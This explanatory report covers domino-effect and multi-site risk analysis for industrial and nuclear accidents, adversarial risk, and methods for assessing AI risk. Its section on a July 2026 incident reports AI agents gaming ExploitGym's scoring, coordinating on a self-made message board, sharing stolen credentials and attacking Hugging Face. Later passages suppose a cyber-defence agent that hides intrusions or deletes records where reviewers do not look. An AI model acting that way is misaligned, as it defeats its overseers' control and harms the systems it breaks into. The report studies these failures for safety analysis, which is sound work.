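An example with invented figures shows how the choice of threshold changes the predicted spread of a fire. Suppose tank A is burning, and the heat 20 metres from the centre of the fire is 40 kW/m². In a simple model, heat falls with the square of the distance, so tank B, 30 metres away, receives 40 × (20/30)², or about 18 kW/m², and tank C, 40 metres away, receives 10 kW/m². With a threshold of 15 kW/m², the danger zone extends about 33 metres from the centre, and the fire could spread to B but not to C. With a threshold of 30 kW/m², the zone extends about 23 metres, and the fire could spread to neither tank.

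A fixed threshold also ignores time, although a tank that survives five minutes of heat may not survive an hour. A *probit* model replaces the threshold with a curve that gives the probability of damage at each level of heat or blast. For fires, analysts can compare how long the heated tank would last with how long firefighters need to start cooling it. If tank B would last 15 minutes, and firefighters could start cooling it within that time in 60% of fires, the fire would spread to B in the other 40%. If tank A caught fire once in 1,000 years, A and B would burn together once in 2,500 years.

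The second fire also adds to the heat reaching C. Suppose C is 40 metres from B as well, and B burns as fiercely as A. C now receives 10 kW/m² from each fire. The total of 20 is above the threshold of 15, although neither fire would reach it alone. An analyst who checked the fires separately would wrongly conclude that C was safe.

Small accidents can therefore lead to much larger ones. *Quantitative risk assessment of domino effect in Natech scenarios triggered by lightning* (Misuri, Antonioni and Cozzani, 2020) reports that lightning causes more natech accidents at ordinary storage tanks than any other natural hazard. The fires are usually small and local, but they can spread to nearby pressurised vessels and then threaten a much larger area.

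### Following longer chains

Analysts use event trees to work out whether a leak will catch fire, and can also use them to follow a fire from tank to tank. For example, tank C might have a 50% chance of catching fire if tanks A and B are both burning, and a 5% chance if only A is. The threshold method would have put the 5% chance at zero.

| Tanks that burn | Calculation | Share of fires at A |
|---|---|---|
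| A only | 0.6 × 0.95 | 57% |
| A and C | 0.6 × 0.05 | 3% |
| A and B | 0.4 × 0.5 | 20% |
| All three | 0.4 × 0.5 | 20% |

A *Bayesian network* presents the same information in a diagram, with an arrow from A to B and arrows from both to C. Each tank has a table of its chances of catching fire, with one row for every combination of conditions at the tanks whose arrows lead to it. Analysts can also use the network to reason backwards. If firefighters see C burning while smoke hides B, they can work out that B is probably burning too. C burns in 23 of every 100 fires at A, and B also burns in 20 of those 23, so the probability that B is burning is about 87%.

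The conditional probability tables grow quickly. A tank with ten neighbours that could set it alight needs 1,024 rows. Kabir and colleagues' 22-node network for explosions after earthquakes required 4,975 conditional probabilities. Accident records could hardly supply reliable figures for that many combinations.

Timing is also a problem for both methods. In the event tree above, the branches for B come before the branches for C. If C caught fire first, B would receive about 28 kW/m² instead of 18 and would be more likely to fail, but the tree has no branch for this. Adding branches for every possible order soon becomes impractical, since ten tanks can catch fire in more than 3.6 million orders.

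Loops are a problem for Bayesian networks because the arrows cannot lead back to where they started. When two burning tanks heat each other, analysts have to choose one direction or copy the network for each time step. Simple event trees have a similar problem with repair because they treat a failed component as failed for good. At Izmit, firefighters put out the fires in two of the four naphtha tanks before the fire spread again.

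Simulation handles all three better. A computer can simulate an accident thousands of times, tracking when tanks ignite, firefighters arrive and fires restart. Among the methods analysts have tried, He and colleagues list *Monte Carlo* simulation, which draws each event at random, and *Petri nets*, which track how a system moves from one state to another. But simulation needs even more inputs, such as how long each repair takes, and its results are only as good as those inputs.

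### From one reactor to a whole site

Nuclear analysts long studied one reactor at a time, which left out failures that spread between reactors. The IAEA's *Technical Approach to Probabilistic Safety Assessment for Multiple Reactor Units* (2019) explains that most studies treated each unit as completely independent. Yet most plants have at least two reactors, which typically share a grid connection and a source of cooling water. Some also share buildings and safety systems. Every plant also has other radioactive material on site, such as spent fuel.

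The IAEA sets out eight steps for studying the risk from a whole nuclear site. Analysts choose what to include and how to measure risk, then study each reactor separately. Next, they look for events that could affect several reactors and trace how these could damage the cores and then release radioactive material. They estimate how much material would escape and whom it would harm. Finally, they combine the results for the site.

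A site with two reactors shows why the measure matters. Suppose each reactor suffers core damage once in 100,000 years, and one in ten of those accidents also damages the other reactor's core. Accidents that damage both cores happen once in a million years. If the reactors failed independently, both would be damaged in the same year only about once in ten billion years. The *site core damage frequency*, which counts accidents that damage at least one core, is 1.9 per 100,000 years. An analyst who simply added the two single-reactor figures would get 2 per 100,000 years, which is almost the same, and would miss the accidents that damage both.

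The calculation does not show why both reactors fail in those accidents. At Fukushima Daiichi, the flood disabled several units at once, and explosions then spread damage between them. To prevent a repeat, an owner would need to address both the flooding and the spread of damage between units.

### Telling spread from a shared cause

An analyst can distinguish spread from common cause by asking whether the second failure would still have happened if someone had prevented the first. If an earthquake breaks tanks A and B because both have weak anchor bolts, B would have broken even if A had been saved, so the failures have a common cause. If A catches fire and sets B alight, preventing the first fire would have saved B, so the accident spread.

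The two problems need different remedies, as with the backup generator at the imaginary riverside plant. A fire wall between the tanks would limit spread, while stronger bolts would address the common cause.

A natural hazard can cause both problems at once, as Misuri notes in a doctoral thesis. Timing alone is weak evidence that one failure caused another, as the misleading pressure reading at Fukushima's Unit 2 showed. Two fires that start a minute apart may have the same cause, and a shared defect may break two tanks a year apart.

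In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki apply both ideas to AI. They treat the spread of harm as a separate step between the first failure and a catastrophe, and argue that evidence for one step doesn't establish the others. They also warn that failures may be correlated if important institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. Blocking one route to disaster may then not be enough, because the shared weakness remains. Preventing a disaster and recovering from it may also depend on the same infrastructure. The paper is conceptual and does not estimate how likely any of this is.

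Other work on AI does not separate common causes from failures that spread. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes minor defects in a widely used model as propagating through all the products built on it. This is closer to a common cause, since fixing one product would leave the defect in the rest. In another of the paper's examples, failure does spread from one system to another and could form a loop. If an AI system controlled the water supply that cools data centres, its failure could shut down the data centres, including those that run the system itself.

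### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a known flaw to break into software. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, conducted the investigation. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report.

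OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them used a shared message board that the agents had made. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym scored their answers so that they could cheat.

The incident is the best available test of whether analysts can distinguish failures that spread from one AI system to another from failures that share a common cause. It was not a compound AI failure, since neither war nor misuse played a part.

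| Link in the incident | Kind | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Many agents looked for ways to cheat | Common cause | Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended |
| They behaved in similar ways | Common cause | About 95% of those in the attack were copies of one research model |
| They used stolen login details | Spread | One agent found working details and posted them for the others |
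| Hundreds switched to the attack | Mostly spread | Participation jumped after agents posted a method that worked |
| Many stopped at the same time on 12 July | Probably common cause | They stopped together without having discussed it |

The evidence about impossible tasks is strong. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those 198 make up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board. A task that no model had solved was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

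Training was another common cause. OpenAI found that the research model had sometimes earned rewards in training for probing systems outside its task, and that it did so more often as training went on. The model had also learned to communicate with other agents through improvised channels. All its copies had these habits, whether or not they exchanged messages.

The timing of the attack is evidence that participation spread between agents. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before other agents confirmed that a method of getting data from Hugging Face's servers worked. Participation then rose above 90%. That figure covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. It is higher than the 58% implied by 700 out of 1,200, partly because the 1,200 include agents that were not active at the time.

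A smaller episode shows how investigators can distinguish independent invention from copying. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea because the main list of messages had become too long. METR found no sign that it had copied the first, and both agents may have thought of it because they were similar models with the same problem. Later, an agent inspected a mailbox and wrote in its recorded reasoning that it would adopt the convention, which makes this a clear case of copying. Investigators of a chemical accident have no comparable record of why a tank caught fire.

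OpenAI had also unintentionally tested what happens when someone removes a channel but leaves the common causes in place, in this case the impossible tasks and the model's habits. Agents had used an earlier message board in June. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the internal service that hosted it, which erased the messages, and resumed the tests the next day. Agents were communicating again within about 20 hours of the first new runs in METR's data.

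After the attack, OpenAI addressed both kinds of link. It removed the shared service from the research environment and at first blocked all outgoing network traffic, which made it harder for failures to spread. It also shut down the research model and its close relatives, and it plans to change how it trains its models.

METR's evidence has two important gaps. Its investigators studied only agents that had used the board, so they could not compare them with similar agents that never found it. If a few of those other agents had attacked Hugging Face on their own, common causes would explain more of the attack than the table suggests. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the enormous records, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them, so the model could be a common cause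 of both the attack and errors in the investigation.

### What takes the place of distance

Analysts can calculate which tanks a fire threatens because heat weakens with distance and engineers can measure it. Information does not weaken as it spreads, so the five-hundredth agent to read a password on a message board receives the same password as the first. A single post can also reach hundreds of agents at once, whereas fire usually spreads from a tank to its neighbours.

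Permissions and shared channels partly determine how easily a failure can spread between agents, as physical distance does between industrial sites. Two agents that cannot reach a common channel are far apart in this sense, even if they run on the same computer. But that separation can disappear quickly if the agents find a new channel, as OpenAI's agents did in July. An analyst who mapped only the official connections between those agents would have concluded that nothing could spread.

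A shared model can be a common cause of failures, and it can also help them spread by making it easier for agents to understand each other. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too brief to make sense on their own, and suggests this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

The nearest thing to a damage threshold is how much it takes to make an agent join in. This varied between agents, and at least one refused to take part after judging the attack malicious. Others tried to recruit agents that had almost used up their computing allowance, pressing them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might help the group. A steel tank also weakens as it heats up, but engineers can test how fast, and they have no comparable test for an agent's willingness to join.

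No published unit seems to do for AI systems what kW/m² does for fires. Kolt and colleagues consider interconnectedness central to judging how far an AI failure could spread, but they discuss it only qualitatively. The closest measurements come from the incident itself. Besides METR's participation figures, OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board if it let them reason for longer. It also built a test of how often a model compromises its surroundings during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT, but this test measures how often a first failure occurs, not how far it spreads.

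Researchers could measure spread directly by giving identical agents the same impossible task in a sealed test network, letting half of them read a board on which other agents were cheating, and keeping the other half apart. Cheating in the isolated group would show the effect of common causes, and any extra cheating in the connected group would show the effect of spread. Researchers could also vary the number of cheating agents on the board to look for a threshold. The result might not hold for the next model, just as a threshold for steel tanks would not hold for plastic ones.

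For now, domino analysis does poorly on two parts of the transfer test. For AI, the inputs don't exist, and the assumption that harm weakens with distance is wrong. Event trees would have been especially unsuited to July's events, because an analyst would probably have ended the tree at OpenAI's repair on 6 July and treated the problem as solved.

The method is more useful for making decisions, because choosing between remedies doesn't always require probabilities. Suppose an army runs 500 copies of a cyber-defence agent. Preventing the copies from communicating would limit the spread of a failure, but all 500 would still share any flaw in the model. To protect against that, the army would need to run some of its agents on a different model. In wartime, isolation would also prevent an agent that detected a real attack from warning the others directly. The army could route such warnings through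 its staff if it had enough people to read them.

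## Where deliberate actors and adapting systems break the method

Natech analysts rely on three facts about natural hazards. Raising a seawall does not change how often tsunamis occur. An accident at a refinery does not cause a second earthquake. Large earthquakes strike a region at a rate steady enough to estimate from past centuries.

There are exceptions. A levee on one bank of a river can push floodwater onto the other, and companies have set off earthquakes by pumping wastewater underground. But engineers can allow for these effects by studying the physics. War, misuse and misalignment can break all three assumptions at once, and they are harder to allow for because people and AI systems can respond to what the defenders do.

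### When attackers respond to the defences

After the September 2001 attacks, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted methods from nuclear safety to assess the risk of terrorism. It multiplied threat (the probability of an attack) by vulnerability (the probability that the attack succeeds) and consequence. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) argued that such formulas can be a poor guide to where to spend money on protection.

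An example with invented figures shows why. Once a year, a group attacks either a refinery or a chemical plant, choosing the site where it is more likely to succeed. At first, that is the refinery. A successful attack on either site would kill 100 people. One company owns both sites and can afford to lower the attacker's chances of success by a total of 40 percentage points across the two.

| Where the owner spends | Chance of success at refinery | Chance of success at chemical plant | Expected deaths if attackers always choose the refinery | Expected deaths if attackers choose the easier target |
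|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 50% | 40% | 50 | 50 |
| All at the refinery | 10% | 40% | 10 | 40 |
| Split between the two | 25% | 25% | 25 | 25 |

An analyst who took the attack frequencies from past records would see attacks only on the refinery, recommend spending everything there, and expect deaths to fall by 80%. But the group would move to the chemical plant, so deaths would fall by only 20%, whereas splitting the money would have halved them. If a successful attack on the chemical plant killed 200 people, spending everything at the refinery would raise expected deaths from 50 to 80.

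Something similar could happen with AI misuse. If one company tightened the safeguards on its model, some criminals would switch to a model with weaker ones. The company's misuse figures would then improve more than public safety would.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, go further and argue that an estimate can become wrong because the attacker learns it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they will probably fail. The third attack becomes certain, and the two ranked most likely never happen. A different attacker might trust the ranking and choose the attack the experts consider most likely to succeed, which would make the ranking come true even if they had drawn it at random.

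Keeping the analysis secret would not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, everyone initially believes that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. If successful, either would kill a million people. The defenders can reduce the death toll to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. The defenders' best choice depends on what the attacker can find out first. Of the three cases below, Brown and Cox work out the middle one, and the other two follow from their figures.

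| What the attacker can find out | Expected deaths if defenders concentrate on B | Expected deaths if they protect against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Defenders who assumed the attacker knew only what they knew would concentrate on B. If they were wrong, expected deaths could be almost six times what they had planned for. Brown and Cox recommend *robust optimization*, which here means choosing the plan with the least bad worst case. That plan is to protect against both, since expected deaths under it never exceed 144,000.

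Brown and Cox also claim that the defenders' risk is lowest when the attacker can research both options, because the attacker then gives up 28% of the time. But by their own figures, the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%, because the attacker fails less often when he does try.

Past data can mislead defenders as well. Brown and Cox imagine records of two kinds of attack by two kinds of attacker.

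| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better than A for both groups. A looks four times as dangerous in the bottom row only because the elite attackers have mostly used it. Defenders who see only that row might strengthen the defences against A, which could push everyone towards B and roughly double each group's success rate. Records of AI misuse could mislead in the same way if they did not distinguish skilled users from novices.

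Barry Ezell, one of the analysts Brown and Cox had criticised, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot account for knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. They are right on both points, but a counterexample doesn't show how often fixed probabilities mislead in practice. Fixed probabilities may do little damage when the attacker is badly informed or cares about only one target.

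### The reply from game theory

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In *Game Theory and Risk Analysis*, Cox (2009) calls it "deeply complementary" to risk analysis. Many of the problems that involve both are attacker-defender games, in which the defender protects some targets and the attacker sees which ones before choosing where to strike. Cox says analysts can solve many of these games without most of the concepts of game theory.

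They can use a two-level model, which SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* describes in a passage from Cox's 2008 paper. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that does best against that response. The last column of the table for the refinery and chemical plant uses a model of this kind, with risk analysis to estimate the chances of success and the number of deaths, and game theory to work out which target the attacker would choose.

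Such a model needs information about the attacker's goals and knowledge. Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, criticise standard game theory for assuming that both sides share full knowledge of the game. They also ask what the defender should do if the game has several possible solutions. In their alternative, *adversarial risk analysis*, the analyst advises only the defender and estimates what the attacker will decide.

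In the refinery example, the owner might not know whether the attackers will notice the new defences. If they do, spending everything at the refinery leads to 40 expected deaths, and if they don't, it leads to 10. Splitting the money leads to 25 either way, so it is better if the chance that the attackers notice is above 50%. The owner still has to judge whether the chance is above or below 50%, but doesn't need to estimate it exactly.

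This approach suits misuse better than misalignment. A criminal who wants money has fairly predictable aims, while even the developers of a misaligned AI system may not know its aims. Its behaviour can still change in response to safeguards. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* warns that an AI system can discover and exploit ways of failing that nobody knew about. This can happen without the system planning it. If an army retrained its cyber-defence agent whenever reviewers caught it deleting records, the training might teach it to delete fewer records, or to delete them where reviewers don't look. The failure rate reviewers measured before the retraining would no longer apply.

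### What engineers kept when they studied attacks and war

Engineers have extended their methods to deliberate triggers, mostly by dropping the frequency term. An attacker can choose a combination of tanks that an analyst of ordinary accidents would have dismissed. In July 2015, for example, two storage tanks several hundred metres apart caught fire on the same night at a petrochemical plant in Berre-l'Étang, in the south of France, and the authorities treated the fires as a deliberate attack. Heat from one fire was very unlikely to have ignited the other tank at that distance, and two unconnected accidents on the same night would also have been very unlikely.

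Landucci, Cozzani and other natech researchers have studied homemade-bomb attacks on chemical plants. Once they calculate the blast pressure that a bomb of a given size would produce at each tank, they can use much the same damage models and domino thresholds as for an accident. They did not need to know how often someone would plant a bomb. Security assessments of chemical plants generally either assume an attack and work out what would follow, or replace the attack's frequency with ratings of how attractive and how well protected each target is.

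Analysts can therefore still estimate the conditional probability of damage from an attack, but not the yearly risk, which also depends on how often attacks occur. A manager can compare two ways of protecting the same tank from a bomb, but can't tell whether bombs or floods are the greater danger to the plant.

The war in Ukraine has tested nuclear analysis in the same way. In March 2022, Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe. Its six reactors stopped producing electricity that September. The plant lost all outside power ten times between August 2022 and September 2025, and the tenth outage lasted about a month. In June 2023, the destruction of the Kakhovka dam drained the reservoir that had supplied the plant's cooling water, and staff turned to newly drilled wells.

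The engineering of a station blackout is the same in war as in peace, so analysts still need to know how many diesel generators work, how much fuel they have and how soon the water would boil. The long shutdown has given the staff more time because the decay heat has fallen. But nobody could project forward from the ten outages in about three years, because their rate depended on where the front line ran and what each army fired at. Repair times were no more predictable, because crews sometimes had to wait for a local ceasefire to reach a damaged line.

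The IAEA has monitored the plant against seven "pillars" of nuclear safety and security, including outside power, working safety systems, and staff who can make decisions without undue pressure. Like the American FLEX programme, this approach focuses on functions that must continue whatever the threat, and it requires no estimate of how likely an attack is.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, take a similar approach to loss of control over AI. They ask where an organisation uses the system, what the system can reach and what it has permission to do. They don't estimate how likely loss of control is, and they set aside the system's abilities and tendencies as too poorly understood. They say the organisation should grant only the access the task requires and count any military use as high-stakes.

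Stix and colleagues also explain why this could become harder. They expect economic and strategic pressure to push organisations to give AI systems wider access, until some system has enough for misalignment or an ordinary malfunction to cause a loss of control. They call this a "state of vulnerability" and think society will probably reach it unless governments and companies manage the pressure carefully. Their argument is theoretical, but it is useful in practice because an organisation can already check what access its AI systems have, whereas it cannot yet measure misalignment reliably.

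### When influence runs both ways

An analyst studying earthquake damage to a reactor can assume that the damage won't affect the earthquake. But in the AI case, war may hasten the deployment of unsafe systems, and an incident involving one of those systems may make the war worse.

The main support for the first half of this loop is the deployment pressure that Kempkey and colleagues describe. For the second half, they worry about shorter decision times and argue that autonomous weapons could make it harder for a great power to restrain its allies or to deny responsibility for what those allies do.

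Weapons also change as armies fight with them. By 2025, Ukrainian units were using software that lets one person choose a target while a group of drones coordinates the strike. The United States has copied a captured Iranian drone, and analysts warn that Iran could copy American ones. Unlike a new seawall, a new weapon can therefore add to the threat against the army that introduced it.

Kempkey and colleagues have a second formula, besides the one for direct escalation, for how smaller wars make the world more dangerous in general:

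effect of smaller wars on stability × usual rate of great-power crises × chance that a crisis becomes a war

Both formulas run in one direction, from smaller wars to a great-power war. An event tree has the same limitation. Its branches might run from war to hasty deployment, to an AI incident, and then to harm. If the incident makes the war worse, the pressure to deploy rises again, but the tree cannot loop back to the deployment branch.

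The size of the error depends on the strength of the loop. Suppose each escalation of a war leads to an average of 0.5 more, because armies rush to deploy more AI and the enemy mistakes some of the AI's failures for attacks. An event tree that follows the loop once counts 1.5 escalations for every initial one, but the full total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which comes to 2. If the average is 0.1, the tree is almost right, with 1.1 against a full total of about 1.11. If the average is 0.9, the tree counts 1.9 and the full total is 10. If it is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, although in reality the war would end or the armies would run out of systems to deploy.

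Nobody knows the real figure, and it would change during the war. A government that had nearly retaliated over a false alarm might set up a hotline, which would weaken the loop, or it might lose patience, which would strengthen the loop.

Analysts can handle the loop as they do with burning tanks that heat each other, by copying the model for each time step or by simulation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the report of a workshop with 22 experts, describes such extensions as feasible but says they require many more inputs and add uncertainty. A simulation of armies and AI agents might show how a loop could escalate out of control, but it could not show that one will unless someone had measured how the participants respond.

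### When the rates change

Natural hazard rates also change as the climate warms. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated that heavy rain that fell once in ten years before industrialisation had become about 1.3 times as frequent, and would be about 1.7 times as frequent with two degrees of warming. An engineer who sizes a drain from old rainfall records will make it too small.

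The AI problem is similar but probably much larger. If a hazard becomes 1% more frequent each year, doubling in about 70 years, an analyst who averages the past 30 years will underestimate next year's rate by about 14%. If a hazard doubles in frequency every year, an analyst who averages only the past five years will underestimate next year's rate by about 81%. The true rate will then be more than five times the estimate, and a safety margin that easily covers the 14% error will be much too small.

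Rapid growth in AI capabilities does not necessarily double risk every year, because safeguards also improve. Those improvements make the rate of change in risk harder to predict. The workshop's experts noted that attackers and defenders in cybersecurity change their practices from month to month. Climate scientists can use physics to project how rainfall will change, but AI analysts have no comparable theory of how a new model will behave.

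To estimate how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattacks, analysts need to know how often attacks would succeed without it. As AI becomes a routine part of hacking, attacks made without it will be harder to find, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests that researchers may have to recruit volunteers and compare those who have AI help with those who don't.

The same workshop favoured updating risk estimates when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable model, and not only on fixed dates. This would help with sudden jumps only if someone noticed them. Analysts would have to write down the assumptions behind each estimate to tell which ones a new model had overturned.

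The frequency of war is also unstable. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Forecasting individual wars is harder still. Brown and Cox, in their reply to Ezell, quote an evaluation of an American military forecasting programme, which found that simple models could come close to 80% accuracy by relying largely on past events.

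High accuracy can make a conflict forecast seem more useful than it is. If a country fights five two-year wars in a century, a model that always predicts that next year will be like this year will be right in about 90 years out of 100, because it will be wrong only when a war starts or ends. But it will miss the start of every war, which is when an army most needs to know whether its AI agents are ready.

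### The dispute over probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) depends on listing the ways a system can fail and estimating how often each occurs. Specialists disagree about how much of this can be applied to AI.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al.) accepts that the standard form of the method does not work for AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and cables and combine their failure rates, but they can't do this with a neural network. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

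They therefore keep the discipline of PRA and change its inputs. Assessors work through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can act on, and the parts of society it could affect, so that they also consider dangers people don't already talk about. For each danger, they trace a path from the system to the harm and from the harm back to the system. They then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering perhaps a factor of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions.

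The best argument for this method is that companies and governments will decide whether to release AI systems even if they don't use it. Deciding to release a system already implies that the risk is acceptable, and a written estimate at least lets others find the weak assumption. Broad risk bands can also be enough to rank dangers that differ a hundredfold. They are less useful when an adversary reads the ranking, or when a feedback loop could move a risk from one band to another within weeks.

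*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) calls classical PRA "a poor fit without significant adaptation". Its most serious objection is that nobody can validate a model of the AI catastrophes that most worry analysts. Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but these catastrophes have not happened, and waiting for the evidence would defeat the model's purpose.

More detail would not necessarily help, because each added input could be correlated with all the others. Five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45, yet most current models treat their inputs as independent. That assumption is seldom reasonable for AI, because a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. The total risk estimate is also likely to be too low, since no model covers every danger. An underestimate may still help someone choose between safeguards,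 but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Wisakanto is also a co-author of the workshop report, which describes her adapted method as "robust and defensible". It recommends using several models with different assumptions and checking whether they favor the same safeguard, even if their risk estimates differ. The two sides still disagree about how far to trust the numbers, especially when a regulator uses them to set a limit.

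Advocates of systems-theoretic hazard analysis object to the starting point. The best-known form of this analysis is *systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Leveson argues that many accidents happen because components that work as designed interact unsafely. For example, the circuit that may have shut off Unit 1's condenser at Fukushima would have been working as designed, so a list of broken parts would not have included it.

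An STPA analyst first decides which losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. For every instruction a controller can give, the analyst asks whether harm could follow from giving it, failing to give it, giving it at the wrong time, or stopping it too soon or too late. Finally, the analyst looks for what might cause each of the harmful cases.

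For the cyber-defence agent, one dangerous omission would be not revoking its access after it had hidden an intrusion. The analyst would ask how the staff would know about the intrusion, and find that their information came from the agent itself. The analyst would then recommend the separate recorder, without needing to estimate how likely the agent is to be misaligned. Control diagrams also contain loops by design, so they can include the enemy's reaction to the agent and the army's reaction to the enemy. But STPA does not produce probabilities, so a manager with 50 possible problems and money to fix five needs some other way to choose.

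Organisations can use both kinds of method. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) adapt several tools for AI, including STPA, fault trees and Bayesian networks. They found that the nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine sectors each combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of the remaining risk. They think AI should do the same, but say that today's models are too opaque for strong guarantees and call for research into systems that developers could prove safe.

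More evidence could help settle the dispute. The case for adapted PRA would be stronger if separate teams assessed the same AI system and put its risks in the same bands, and if their estimates for common, minor incidents later proved about right. The workshop's doubts would gain support if the teams' answers differed by several bands, small changes in assumptions reversed the ranking of safeguards, or new models made estimates out of date before anyone could use them. The case for STPA would be stronger if its users found dangers that the other teams had missed and those dangers later caused real incidents, and weaker if its users produced long lists in which the real causes were no easier to spot.

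Researchers could begin with past incidents, giving each team a description of an AI test environment as it was before an incident, such as OpenAI's in June 2026, and asking what might go wrong. The attack on Hugging Face is too well known for a fair test, so companies would have to release the details of an incident that the teams had not heard about.
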